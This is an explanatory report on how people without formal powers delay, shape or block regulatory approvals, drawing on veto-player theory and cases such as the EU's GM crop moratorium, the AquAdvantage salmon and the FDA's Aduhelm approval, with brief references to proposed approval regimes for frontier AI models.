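# Informal vetoes and private influence in the approval of powerful technologies, including frontier AI

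## What an approval body does and what makes a veto informal

Under approval regulation, the law requires a firm to test a product and obtain a licence from a public authority, called the approval body, before releasing it. Governments apply this form of regulation to medicines, medical devices, nuclear reactors and other products whose failures could cause widespread harm. Researchers, companies and campaigners have also proposed it for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable available at the time. The best-known approval body is the US Food and Drug Administration. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) reduces the agency's method to mandatory testing linked to a regulator's veto.

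That veto is formal because a law or rule gives a named person or body the power to refuse. Many others who care about the outcome have no such power, including ministers, legislators, rival firms, trade associations and officials in neighbouring departments. Some of them can still stop an approval, delay it for months, change its terms or speed it up. Their chances depend a good deal on the route an application takes.

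### The stages of an approval

In an invented case, a company called Tarn Seeds has edited a potato's genes to make it resist blight. It wants to sell the potato in a country where a Plant Authority must first approve any such crop. Procedures vary by country and product, but most include steps like the following.

Before filing anything, Tarn's scientists meet the Authority's staff informally to ask which field trials the Authority will expect. Nobody can lawfully refuse at this point because there is no application, but a firm that learns it will need two more seasons of trials may well give up. Tarn then files a dossier with its trial results and its plan for keeping the crop apart from other potatoes. The registry must take the dossier. An official then does a completeness check, comparing the dossier with a list of required documents, and may send it back if something is missing. This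 power of refusal is lawful but narrow, since it covers missing documents and not the safety of the potato.

Once the file is complete, the Authority's toxicologists and agronomists review it, ask Tarn questions and write a recommendation. They cannot refuse the application unless the Authority's board has delegated that power to them. A committee of outside scientists then gives its opinion, which the board may disregard. The board's five members decide whether to approve the potato, approve it with conditions or turn it down. Some statutes add a second formal veto at this stage, such as requiring an environment minister to countersign. The Authority then publishes its reasons, which matter if Tarn or an aggrieved opponent appeals. A court may annul the decision or send it back, usually based on whether the Authority followed the law.

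The legal power to refuse on the merits therefore lies in one place, or two if a minister must sign. But a reviewer must also find time to read the file, the committee must set a meeting date, and someone must put the potato on the board's agenda. Each of these steps is a possible informal veto point, where someone without a legal power to refuse can in practice stop or delay a decision.

### Veto points and veto players

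The term "veto point" comes from the study of legislation. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, asked why doctors' associations had blocked national health insurance in some West European countries but not in others. As late as 1929, the governments of Sweden, France and Switzerland only subsidised voluntary insurance. By 1970, Sweden had national health insurance, controls on doctors' fees and a salaried hospital service, and France had the first two. Swiss politicians had repeatedly tried and failed to enact national insurance.

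The strength of the profession does not explain this. Swedish doctors were the least successful lobby of the three, even though they were the scarcest and well over 90% of them belonged to a single association. Sweden had 1,120 inhabitants per doctor in 1959, compared with 710 in Switzerland. The successful associations did not win by striking, either.

Immergut argues that a law needs agreement at several successive points, and that groups gain influence when they can reach the people at a point where agreement is uncertain. Swedish cabinets had secure majorities in both chambers, so nobody later in the process could undo their decisions. In the French Fourth Republic, unstable majorities let members of parliament overturn the government's proposals, and doctors had friends in parliament. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had passed. She concluded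 that there are "veto points within political systems and not veto groups within societies". By this reasoning, an exporters' association worried about foreign buyers of the potato may be rich, united and well connected and still get nowhere unless it can reach someone able to hold up the file.

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, analyzes vetoes by actor rather than by place. He defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The outcomes that all veto players prefer to the status quo form the "winset". Adding a player can only remove outcomes from this set, so his first proposition is that adding a veto player never makes change easier.

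Adding a player with a veto need not make change harder either. Suppose the only open question about the potato is how wide a strip of bare land must separate it from neighbouring fields. The board prefers approval to no approval if the strip is at least 20 metres wide, and Tarn thinks the crop is worth selling if the strip is no wider than 100 metres, so both would accept any width from 20 to 100 metres. If a new player insists on at least 80 metres, the range shrinks to 80–100 metres. If the new player would accept 10 metres, the range stays the same. If the new player insists on 120 metres, no width is acceptable to everyone, and the potato stays off the market even though each party would have agreed to some version of it.

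Tsebelis also showed that change becomes harder as the players stand further apart along the same line, and as each collective player becomes more united internally. A divided board can assemble a majority for more alternatives to the status quo than a like-minded board can. His later book, *Veto Players* (2002), discusses at greater length the agenda setter, the player who puts a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the others and can pick whichever acceptable outcome suits it best. Staff who draft licence conditions come close to this position if the board only votes yes or no. With the range at 20 to 100 metres, a drafter who prefers 90 can propose it and the board will accept.

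This theory's weakness for this report is how it identifies veto players. Tsebelis looks for them in the constitution (a president, a legislative chamber) or in the party system (the members of a coalition), so he would miss a deputy minister who telephones the Plant Authority. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, put identifying the relevant players first among the problems that empirical studies face. The opposite error is to assume that every veto point on paper blocks something. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021), a comparison of health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, argues that an opposition's ability to use veto points depends on how stable relations are among the parties and between parties and voters.

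### Two tests for an informal veto

A person holds an informal veto over a decision if they have no legal power to refuse it, but the decision still does not proceed without their consent.

Suppose the board is ready to vote on the potato in March. A deputy trade minister, who has no role under the statute, tells the Authority's director that she would like to be comfortable with the export risks first. The director leaves the potato off the March agenda, and then off the June agenda. No one has refused anything, so Tarn has no decision to appeal. The deputy minister has an informal veto if the director won't list the item until she agrees and would list it as soon as she did. She doesn't have one if he would have listed it in June whatever she said.

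The first test is whether the person has power over this particular decision. The deputy minister may control something else the Authority wants, such as part of its budget, and the director may listen for that reason, but control over the budget does not include the power to refuse the potatoes. The same reasoning applies inside the Authority. The official who runs the completeness check may lawfully return a file with a missing document. But if he keeps returning Tarn's file over trivial gaps because he dislikes gene editing, he is using a narrow power to decide a question that the law leaves to the board, and his veto on that question is informal.

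The second test is harder to apply because it depends on what would have happened without the consent. People who expect an objection often settle it before anyone writes it down, so the most effective informal vetoes may leave no refusal on record. Delay alone proves little, since the Authority may be short of reviewers. Better evidence would be a file that staff had finished and that moved within days of a private assurance, or several files that stopped at the same desk for no stated reason. An objection that delays Tarn by two weeks is influence, whereas one that makes it miss a planting season begins to look like a veto, and no formula determines where one becomes the other.

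An informal veto can involve bribery, but either can occur without the other. If the deputy minister takes money from a rival seed firm in return for her call, she commits bribery, which is wrong because of the payment. Her call could still be an informal veto if she took no money and sincerely feared for the export trade. If Tarn pays a board member for his vote, that is bribery but not an informal veto, because the board member has a lawful vote.

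Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions consistently favour the interests of those it regulates over the public's. The term describes a pattern across many decisions. If the Plant Authority spends ten years readily approving crops from the established seed firms and finding fault with those from newcomers, that suggests capture, even if nobody outside the Authority ever delayed an application. The deputy minister's single intervention would not show capture, and it might even serve the public.

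Legitimate consultation can look very similar to an informal veto from the outside. The exporters' association writes to the Authority during the comment period, its letter goes into the public file, and the board then adds a condition that Tarn must label its sacks. The association has changed the outcome, but it has no veto, because the board could have answered the letter in its published reasons and approved the potato without the condition. Consultation becomes an informal veto if the director refuses to list the application until the association withdraws its letter.

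All these examples work against Tarn, but someone can hold up a refusal in the same way. The reviewers might want a second season of field data and draft a refusal, while the deputy minister this time wants the potato approved before a trade visit. The director could then keep the draft from the board, ask the reviewers to reconsider, and have the expert committee consider a narrower question for which one season of data is enough. The refusal would not proceed without the deputy minister's consent, so she would pass both tests, and her influence would push the approval through.

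Much also depends on what happens if nobody decides. Tsebelis remarked that "default solution" would be a more exact term than "status quo", since inaction does not always leave things as they were. Under most approval regulation, the product stays off the market by default, which favours its opponents. Where a statute treats an expired deadline as consent, leaving the same item off the agenda would allow Tarn's potatoes to be planted.

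### The arithmetic of many consents

Every additional consent, lawful or informal, is one more chance for an application to fail. Pressman and Wildavsky (1984; first edition 1973) examined this problem in *Implementation*, through a federal job-creation project in Oakland, California. The US Economic Development Administration was to pay for a hangar and terminal, and the company that leased the terminal would expand and hire minority workers. Congress had supplied the money, local actors seemed favourable and there was little open conflict. Yet after several years, almost none of the project had been carried out (O'Toole, 2011, *The EDA in Oakland*). Pressman and Wildavsky blamed everyday causes, above all the number of approvals the project needed from different participants.

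Suppose a project needs 70 clearances and each is 99% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all 70 succeed is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%. At 95% per clearance the chance falls below 3%, and at 90% it is roughly 1 in 1,600. An approval usually involves fewer consents than that, but a handful of informal ones can still lower its chance noticeably. If Tarn needs eight consents at 95% each, its chance is about 66%. Four more at the same odds, from people whom the statute does not mention, bring it down to 54%.

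The calculated chance of approval is low because it assumes independence, meaning that one person's answer doesn't change the odds of the next person's. This is seldom realistic, because officials watch each other. If the expert committee endorses the potato, a nervous board member can cite that endorsement to defend a yes vote, so the second consent is more likely given the first than it would be on its own. In the extreme case where the other 69 people copy the first, the chance of getting all 70 consents is 99%.

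Bowen (1982) reworked the model with conditional probabilities of this kind and became much more optimistic about success. Her version also explained tactics that experienced applicants already use. One is to ask again. If Tarn may ask each of 70 people a second time, and the second request has the same 99% chance as the first, the overall probability rises from one half to more than 99%. Another is to package the clearances. With ten bundles at 99% each, the overall probability is about 90%. A third is to start a bandwagon by first approaching the people whom others follow.

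Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, was harsher on the original. He found no empirical basis for the probabilities and thought the model fitted only one special case of how programmes are carried out. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on each other. The coin toss is best taken as a warning about long chains rather than a forecast for any real application.

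Dependence among the consents improves the overall odds of approval, but it leaves the remaining risk with fewer people, which is a drawback for anyone worried about informal vetoes. If everyone is waiting to hear what the deputy trade minister thinks, her consent almost settles the decision, so Tarn and its opponents have the same reason to seek her out.

Bargaining also changes the odds of approval, because people can ask for something in return for their consent. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis assumes that no rational player accepts an outcome worse than the status quo, and he sets aside cases in which a player receives a specific payoff for agreeing. Negotiations over approvals can include such payoffs. The player who demanded a strip of 120 metres might accept 100 if Tarn also paid for a testing laboratory at the port, which would make a deal possible where none had been. The approval would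 then go through on different terms, and the published reasons might never mention the laboratory. Anyone whose consent is needed also has a reason to exaggerate their reluctance, since Tarn will pay more to someone it believes might refuse. When many people must consent, each can bargain as though only their consent were missing, and together they may ask for more than the potato is worth.

People without a formal veto can therefore influence an approval by delaying the file at one of its stages or by bargaining over the terms and settling them before the applicant files. They can also work through an office outside the approval body that has to agree first, or put pressure on the members and staff who decide.

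## How delay works as a refusal

An approval body can block a product without refusing it, because an unapproved product usually stays off the market. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) treat officials' leeway over when to decide as a power in its own right. They point out that critics of the FDA from the 1970s to the 1990s complained about slow drug approvals rather than rejections.

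Suppose the Plant Authority's director leaves Tarn's potato off the agenda. Tarn has to keep paying for its field station and staff, while the director's salary stays the same. If the statute sets no deadline, he breaks no rule. If there is a deadline, he can often pause it by asking Tarn a question, because many procedures don't count the time an applicant spends answering, and he can keep asking questions. Without a decision, Tarn has nothing to appeal and no published reasons to challenge in court.

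### What waiting costs the applicant

A firm loses $10 million for every month that its product stays off the market, and it expects an official to hold its file for six months. The official hints that the file will move if the firm accepts a certain condition. Waiting would cost $60 million, so the firm is better off accepting any condition that costs less, whether or not the law allows the official to ask for it. Even a firm that was certain to win in court would accept a $50 million condition if the court needed six months to hear the case.

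Discounting lowers the figure a little. At an interest rate of 1% a month, six losses of $10 million at the end of each month are worth 10 × (1 − 1.01⁻⁶)/0.01, or about $58 million today. The timing of the condition matters more, because a firm that could wait two years to pay would accept a bill of up to about $74 million. An official can therefore extract more by asking the firm to pay for a laboratory in two years than by asking for cash now.

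The $60 million figure also assumes that the firm never recovers the lost months of sales, as when its patent expires on a fixed date. If the product would earn $10 million a month for ten years whenever sales began, the hold would only postpone that income, at a cost of about $40 million. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has $30 million in the bank would run out of money after three months, so a six-month hold would have the same effect as a refusal.

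Officials seldom announce how long a hold will last. If a hold has a one-in-six chance of ending each month, the firm initially expects to wait six months. If the hold is still in place six months later, the firm expects to wait six more. It would then pay up to $60 million to end the hold, on top of what it has already lost.

So far, delay has cost the official nothing. Suppose instead that she values the condition at $12 million and that each month of delay costs her agency $3 million in fees. She would rather drop the condition than hold the file for more than four months. A firm that knows this risks at most $40 million by resisting, so it will reject a condition costing $50 million that it would have accepted before. If delay cost the agency $15 million a month, she would not hold the file for even one month.

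### The European halt on modified crops

Directive 90/220 governed the release of genetically modified organisms in the European Community in the 1990s. A firm applied to one member state, and if another state objected, the European Commission drafted a decision for a committee of national representatives. The committee could approve the draft only by a qualified majority, which required well over half of the weighted votes. If the committee did not approve it, the draft went to the Council of ministers. If the Council did not act within three months, the Commission was supposed to adopt the draft.

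In June 1999 the environment ministers met to agree on amendments to the directive. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg signed a declaration that they would allow no new authorisations until the Community had rules for labelling and tracing modified products, as edie's *EU* reported. Seven other governments made a milder declaration promising a precautionary approach. Under the weights then in force, the first five held 30 of the 87 votes. A draft needed 62 votes to pass, so 26 were enough to block it.

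None of the five states had a lawful veto. Even together they could only prevent a majority in favour of a product, and the rules then still favoured approval by the Commission. The halt therefore also depended on the Commission withholding approval. According to InforMEA, a portal for environmental law, the later legal finding was that acts or omissions by the five states, the Commission or both prevented approvals.

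In late 2004, after the halt had ended, the Commission asked the member states to make five countries repeal national bans on modified maize and rapeseed. Every proposal fell short of the required majority of 232 votes out of 321, according to FoodNavigator's *Monsanto GM ingredient rejected* (2004). The committee put off its formal vote on a maize called MON863 after the German authority sent in a fresh evaluation of a rat-feeding study on 17 September. The European Food Safety Authority concluded that the evaluation did not change its opinion of the maize. The committee met again on 29 November, about ten weeks after the evaluation was sent in, and still gave no opinion, as the Commission explained in a statement carried in Times Higher Education's *GMOs*.

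In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the European Community's approval of biotech products. The Community categorically denied that a moratorium existed. On 29 September 2006 the WTO's panel found that the Community had applied a general de facto moratorium, a halt to approvals that no one had formally decided, from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative, gives these dates, but other accounts start the halt in October 1998. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's summary of the interim report, the panel found a declaration by five governments especially persuasive.

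The panel ruled narrowly that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in approval procedures that WTO members must complete promptly. It found such delay in 24 of the 27 pending applications before it, by USTR's count. It did not rule on the European approval legislation, which nobody had challenged. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, published by the American Society of International Law, explains that the panel also did not treat the moratorium as a health measure in its own right. Governments remained free to reject a modified crop, as the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* stresses from the other side of the dispute, but they had to decide on applications without undue delay.

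The ruling came more than seven years after the declaration. According to Our World Is Not For Sale, a campaign network, the panel told the Community to end the moratorium only to the extent that it had not already ended. A Commission spokesman replied that the situation had changed, since the EU had decided on ten modified products after the complaint and was reviewing more than 30 others. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* reported that US industry groups put their lost exports at about $300 million a year since 1998. The ruling awarded no compensation for these claimed losses.

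Lieberman and Zito observe in *Contested frames* that the panel imposed no sanctions and that four years later modified foods were still hard to find in European shops. Delayed approval cannot explain all of that scarcity, because supermarkets may decline to stock approved foods.

### The reported hold on the AquAdvantage salmon

AquaBounty Technologies, a small biotechnology company, engineered an Atlantic salmon to reach market size in half the normal time. Van Eenennaam and Muir explain in *Transgenic salmon* that the FDA regulates modified animals under its rules for new animal drugs. The company had to show that the product was safe and effective and provide an assessment of its environmental effects. In 2010 the FDA found the fish safe to eat, but the environmental assessment was still outstanding.

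In 2012, the FDA took more than seven months to release its draft assessment of AquaBounty's genetically engineered salmon. The draft was dated 4 May, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Groups criticize delay in release of GE salmon documents* (2013). The agency posted it online on 21 December, and FDA's *AquAdvantage Salmon* dates its release for public comment to 26 December. In the meantime, AquaBounty's chief executive, Ron Stotish, complained publicly that the FDA's commissioner had said in May that publication would come very soon, and that four months later nothing had appeared (Towers, *US Government Accused of Un-Scientific Delay in GE Salmon Approval*).

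The explanation for the gap is only an allegation. On 19 December Jon Entine, who ran the Genetic Literacy Project, a group sympathetic to biotechnology, reported in Slate (2012) that the White House had put the release on hold, citing unnamed government sources. The sources said that in late spring the office of the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, and officials linked to Valerie Jarrett at the White House had discussed the political implications of approving the fish in an election year. Many of the president's supporters opposed approval. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Did White House Suppress Science on GMO Salmon?* (2012) quotes this passage and a later claim that the White House dropped the hold within hours of the article.

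These accounts all rely on Entine's reporting, so they count as one source. Genetic Literacy Project's *Obama’s Science Commitment, FDA Face Ethics Scrutiny in Wake of GMO Salmon* (2012) describes a leaked draft he had, dated 19 April, which supports his claim that staff had a version ready by spring. The draft does not establish who stopped it. None of the accounts includes a written order or a named official who admits to giving one.

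The strongest circumstantial evidence is the timing, since the FDA published the assessment two days after the article appeared. One would expect such a quick release if an informal veto had been holding up a finished document. But the agency might also have been slow to clear the assessment and then hurried it out from embarrassment, and White House offices routinely review some sensitive agency documents.

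Even if everything Entine's sources told him is true, the hold explains only part of the wait. The FDA approved the salmon in November 2015, 62 months after its public hearings in September 2010, and the alleged hold covers fewer than eight of those months. The agency had said it did not intend to extend its 60-day comment period, but it did so in February 2013. The trade association BIO protested in *FDA Delay of Salmon Approval is a Blow to Science and Business*.

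### What happens when officials face a deadline

In 1992, Congress gave the FDA a financial reason to avoid delay. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge drug firms for reviews, and in return the agency accepted targets for how quickly to decide. The target was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatment, and 12 months for most others. After 1997, the FDA cut the 12-month target to ten. No law requires the agency to meet the target for a particular drug, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But missing too many targets could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

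Carpenter and colleagues examined how reviewers responded to the targets, using 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the rate of approval among drugs still waiting. Under the six-month target, the rate for priority drugs was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as high as in the eighth. Before the targets existed, the sixth month had no such peak. For other drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month and moved to the tenth when the target did, which makes it hard to attribute the peak to anything except the target.

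The sharp fall after the deadline shows a weakness of the annual goal. Once reviewers miss the date for a drug, it can no longer count towards the goal, so they have much less reason to hurry and the company faces an open-ended wait. Pink Sheet's *Avoiding Drug Review Limbo* reported that drug companies have asked the FDA to announce a new date in such cases instead of leaving the application "in limbo".

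Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, asked whether drugs approved in a hurry had more safety problems. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. They first reported severe problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

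The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Its deputy director for drugs, Douglas Throckmorton, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

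That is about 13 drugs against 11, so a few missing warnings could matter a good deal. The 88 are also only 28% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" and suggests that the two sides classified approvals differently.

The 2012 paper extended the comparison to 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the firm's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that reviewers facing a deadline skimped on the last stages of the review, such as settling the label and the plan for managing risks.

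In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalyzed these data and reported clear errors and missing confounders, which are other factors that could affect both the timing and the safety of a drug. After corrections, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had already disputed the 2008 study, so both sides had previously taken a position on the question.

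Two later studies support the association. Downing and colleagues (2017), whose abstract appears in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, followed new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The drugs with the shortest reviews had fewer safety events, so quick reviews are not necessarily careless, although the FDA may finish sooner with drugs that raise fewer doubts.

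*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges have more adverse effects. Abolishing the legal deadline would leave these habits in place.

All of this evidence is observational. It is strong on timing, because the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the target did. The claim that deadlines make drugs less safe is plausible but unsettled, since difficult drugs may simply take until the last month.

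### Lawsuits and automatic approval

In the US, an applicant can sue an agency for taking too long to decide. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to deal with matters in a reasonable time, and it allows courts to compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". No fixed number of months makes a delay unreasonable. Since Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC (1984), judges have considered whether Congress set a timetable, whether health is at stake and what other work the agency would have to put aside.

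An applicant that sues over a delay and wins gets an order for the agency to decide, and the agency may then reject the application. But in 1991 a federal appeals court refused to give even that order to Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs. The court agreed that the FDA had missed its 180-day statutory limit on Barr's applications, but found that moving Barr to the front of the queue would only have pushed other firms back. A suit can also outlast the delay. If the hold would end in six months and the court needs nine, suing gains the firm nothing, and the firm will have to bring its next product to the same officials.

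Under automatic approval, an application is approved if the regulator misses its deadline, so the applicant doesn't have to go to court. US drug law worked roughly this way until 1962, with applications taking effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of its safety was weak. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects.

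A reviewer acting for a rival firm could have used Kelsey's method just as easily. Where the law rules that method out, an overworked agency must either let products through unexamined or refuse them to be safe. Officials are often more comfortable refusing. Carpenter and colleagues note that a rejection before the deadline often just returns the work to the company, with much less risk to the FDA's reputation. Officials reviewing AI models would face the same choice if testing took longer than a short fixed window, such as the 30-day and 90-day ones considered in the United States.

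### When delay is real caution

Thalidomide is the standard example used to argue for letting officials wait. The case for waiting depends on what they may learn in the meantime and how hard a bad approval is to undo. Suppose a product would bring the public $100 million in benefits if it is safe and do $1 billion of irreversible harm if it is not, and the chance of harm is 5%. Approving it today has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or $45 million. A six-month study would settle the question at a cost of $20 million in testing and lost benefits. Waiting for the study has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 20, or $75 million, because the agency would refuse the product if the study found harm. In this example, waiting is better than approving today whenever the chance of harm exceeds 2%. If no study is under way, the agency learns nothing from the same delay, and the public loses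 any benefits the product would have brought in those six months.

According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the European Community defended its conduct by arguing that it had a right to keep modified organisms off the market until it had carefully assessed their risks. It also invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a serious threat before the science is certain. The United States answered that precaution had no agreed definition and could not override the treaty. The panel, in WTO's *European Communities* (2006), declined to settle the principle's legal status, but it quoted an earlier WTO ruling that responsible governments commonly act prudently where the damage to health could be irreversible.

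The five governments were waiting for labelling and traceability rules, which would help officials find and withdraw a product that proved harmful. The rules could limit the harm from a mistake, but officials would learn little from them about whether any particular maize was dangerous. The German re-evaluation of the MON863 rat study better supports the case for waiting, at least until the food safety authority had answered it. The gap in the salmon review is harder to defend as caution, because the accounts of it mention no study that the FDA was waiting for.

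## Bargaining before an application is filed

Tarn Seeds can win or lose its case before it applies to the Plant Authority. Suppose its scientists ask at an early meeting whether one season of field trials is enough, and the Authority's staff say yes, provided Tarn tests the potato on clay as well as sand. If Tarn runs those trials and applies a year later, the staff can hardly recommend refusal on the grounds that the trials covered only one season. They have therefore largely settled a question that the law leaves to the board, before anyone else has an application to comment on.

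Gatekeeping is control over whether, when and in what form a matter reaches the people who decide it. Advice about trials is only one kind. Staff may also help write the papers the board reads, choose which applications go into a faster queue, or decide that a product falls outside the legal definition and needs no review. In the US scheme for reviewing AI models, for example, whether a model is reviewed can depend on how staff interpret a term such as "covered frontier model".

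### What the drafter of a proposal can get

Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter model shows how much someone can gain by writing the proposal that others vote on. Suppose the country has ten farming regions and Tarn is allowed to plant its potato in one of them, for trials. The board's five members disagree about how many regions to open. The median member, whose preferred number falls in the middle, wants five. The staff, who want all ten, draft the licence, and the board can only accept or reject it.

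Each member prefers whichever number is closer to the one they want. The median member wants five regions, so one and nine are equally far from her choice, and she will accept anything up to nine if she votes yes in a tie. The two members who want at least as many regions as she does will also vote for nine over one, which makes three votes out of five. The staff therefore propose nine regions and get them, even though a majority would have preferred five. If members could amend the draft, the board would choose five.

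The drafter's power depends on how much the median member dislikes the status quo. That member would accept no more than six regions if Tarn could already plant in four, but would accept all ten if Tarn could plant nowhere. Anyone who wants a generous licence therefore has a reason to persuade the board that keeping the status quo would be intolerable.

Staff can also keep a matter from reaching the board. Suppose Tarn may already plant in seven regions and the median member still wants five. She would accept only a change that reduces the number of regions, while the staff want more, so they put nothing on the agenda and the seven regions stay open.

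A lobbyist can exploit this without meeting a board member. In the original example, an exporter who persuades the staff that six regions are enough changes the outcome from nine to six. Someone who wants all ten gains nothing by lobbying the staff, who already ask for as much as the median member will accept, and would have to persuade her instead.

The model assumes that the board cannot amend the draft and that the staff know what the board will accept. A real board can usually send a draft back, and members who expect a better one next month will reject a draft with nine regions. The staff have more power when a rejection would mean a long wait, or when only the staff know which other licences were possible.

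### Private lobbying before US rules are proposed

Most studies of lobbying at US agencies look at the comment period, when an agency has published a proposed rule and invites written comments. Susan Webb Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied ex parte contact in the months or years before the proposal is published. Ex parte contact is private communication with decision-makers about a pending matter without the other interested parties. Court rulings had led many departments to restrict such contact once they published a proposal, but no similar limits applied while officials were still writing it. Changes that a lobbyist wins early also tend to last, because courts often object if the final rule goes beyond the scope of the proposal.

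Yackee chose 19 rules that seven transport agencies finished or withdrew between 2002 and 2005, on subjects such as school bus safety and bridge inspections. Each began with an advance notice, in which the agency describes a problem and asks for comments before drafting a rule. She sampled 230 of the 619 comments on the notices, and 133 of those commenters agreed to a telephone interview. Her coders judged whether each agency had moved towards more or less regulation between the advance notice and the next document, either a proposed rule or a withdrawal. She counted a commenter as successful if the agency moved in the direction they had asked for.

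Of the 126 people who answered the question, 49 said they had communicated with officials about the rule outside their written comment, most often face to face. Yackee estimated that a commenter had a 58% chance of success without private contact and an 82% chance with it. The link remained when she allowed for other tactics, including lobbying through Congress and going to court. Commenters with private contact were also much more likely to have given officials data, studies or draft wording.

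Yackee then looked separately at shaping rules and blocking them. Among the 12 rules that agencies completed, private contact was associated with an 18-percentage-point higher chance of success. Among the seven they withdrew, the gap was 41 points. This suggests that private lobbying may work better for blocking a rule than for changing one, but Yackee describes the results as suggestive. The second figure is based on only 41 people, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

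The main result has weaknesses too. Officials may talk most to people they already agree with, in which case the conversations would not have caused the outcome. When an agency withdraws a rule, everyone who wanted less regulation is counted as successful, including people whose calls made no difference. The findings also concern rules that bind a whole industry, so they apply to the approval of a single product only by analogy.

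Government officials, mostly from state transport departments, made up 39% of the people who had these private contacts, and businesses made up 31%. On a five-point scale, the officials rated their own influence at 2.8 on average, and the businesses rated theirs at 1.8. Businesses may have had reason to understate their influence in an interview, but the figures give little support to the idea that early access mainly serves industry.

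### The FDA and Biogen's Alzheimer's drug

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an independent committee found they were unlikely to succeed. About two months later, Alfred Sandrock, Biogen's head of research, discussed the results with Billy Dunn, the director of the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, which took place on 14 June. Biogen and the FDA agreed there to analyze the data together in a working group.

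Biogen completed its application for Aduhelm in July 2020. In the year before that, the company and the FDA had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The full number is unknown. The FDA had no official record of at least 66 of the calls and emails, and a reviewer said that Biogen kept the records of the joint working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency.

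The FDA's statisticians were less hopeful about the drug than Dunn's office. In September 2019 one of them concluded that the trials had not provided substantial evidence that it worked. From around October, after raising their concerns, the statisticians received no more invitations to the working group.

The agency and the company then wrote a joint briefing paper for the outside scientists who would advise on the drug, though each side normally writes its own. The FDA had used a joint paper only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen could read drafts of the FDA's responses to its arguments. On 9 October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into the company's part of the paper. The statisticians first saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due.

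The advisers met on 6 November 2020, and none of the 11 members recommended approval. Their advice did not bind the FDA. The following April, an internal council of FDA experts also reacted unfavourably to the application. Within three weeks the agency had turned to accelerated approval, a different route that lets it rely on a substitute measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The substitute was the reduction in amyloid plaque. The FDA had not put this option to the advisers or the council, and Dunn had told the advisers in November that the agency was not using amyloid in this way. The head of the statistics office objected that the evidence did not support any kind of approval, but other senior officials backed the new route. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021.

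The FDA and Biogen also discussed the drug's label before Biogen applied. The trials had enrolled only people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, but by March 2020 Biogen understood that the FDA would probably suggest a label covering the disease in general. Some of Biogen's own experts thought the evidence did not support so broad a label, and some staff feared that the company would lose credibility by promoting the drug so widely. Biogen's internal papers contained no plan to push back. The FDA approved the broad label, and a month later, after criticism from doctors, Biogen asked for a narrower one.

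An internal FDA review, completed eight days before the approval, found the early contacts appropriate because patients had so few treatments, but acknowledged that the collaboration went beyond the norm in some respects. The reviewers thought the joint paper was a mistake because the FDA's own offices disagreed about the data. The House committees' staff were more critical of the whole process and recommended that the FDA record all substantive contacts with companies and adopt a protocol for joint papers. Biogen stood by the integrity of its actions, and the FDA told reporters that frequent contact with companies was part of its job, according to Fortune (2022).

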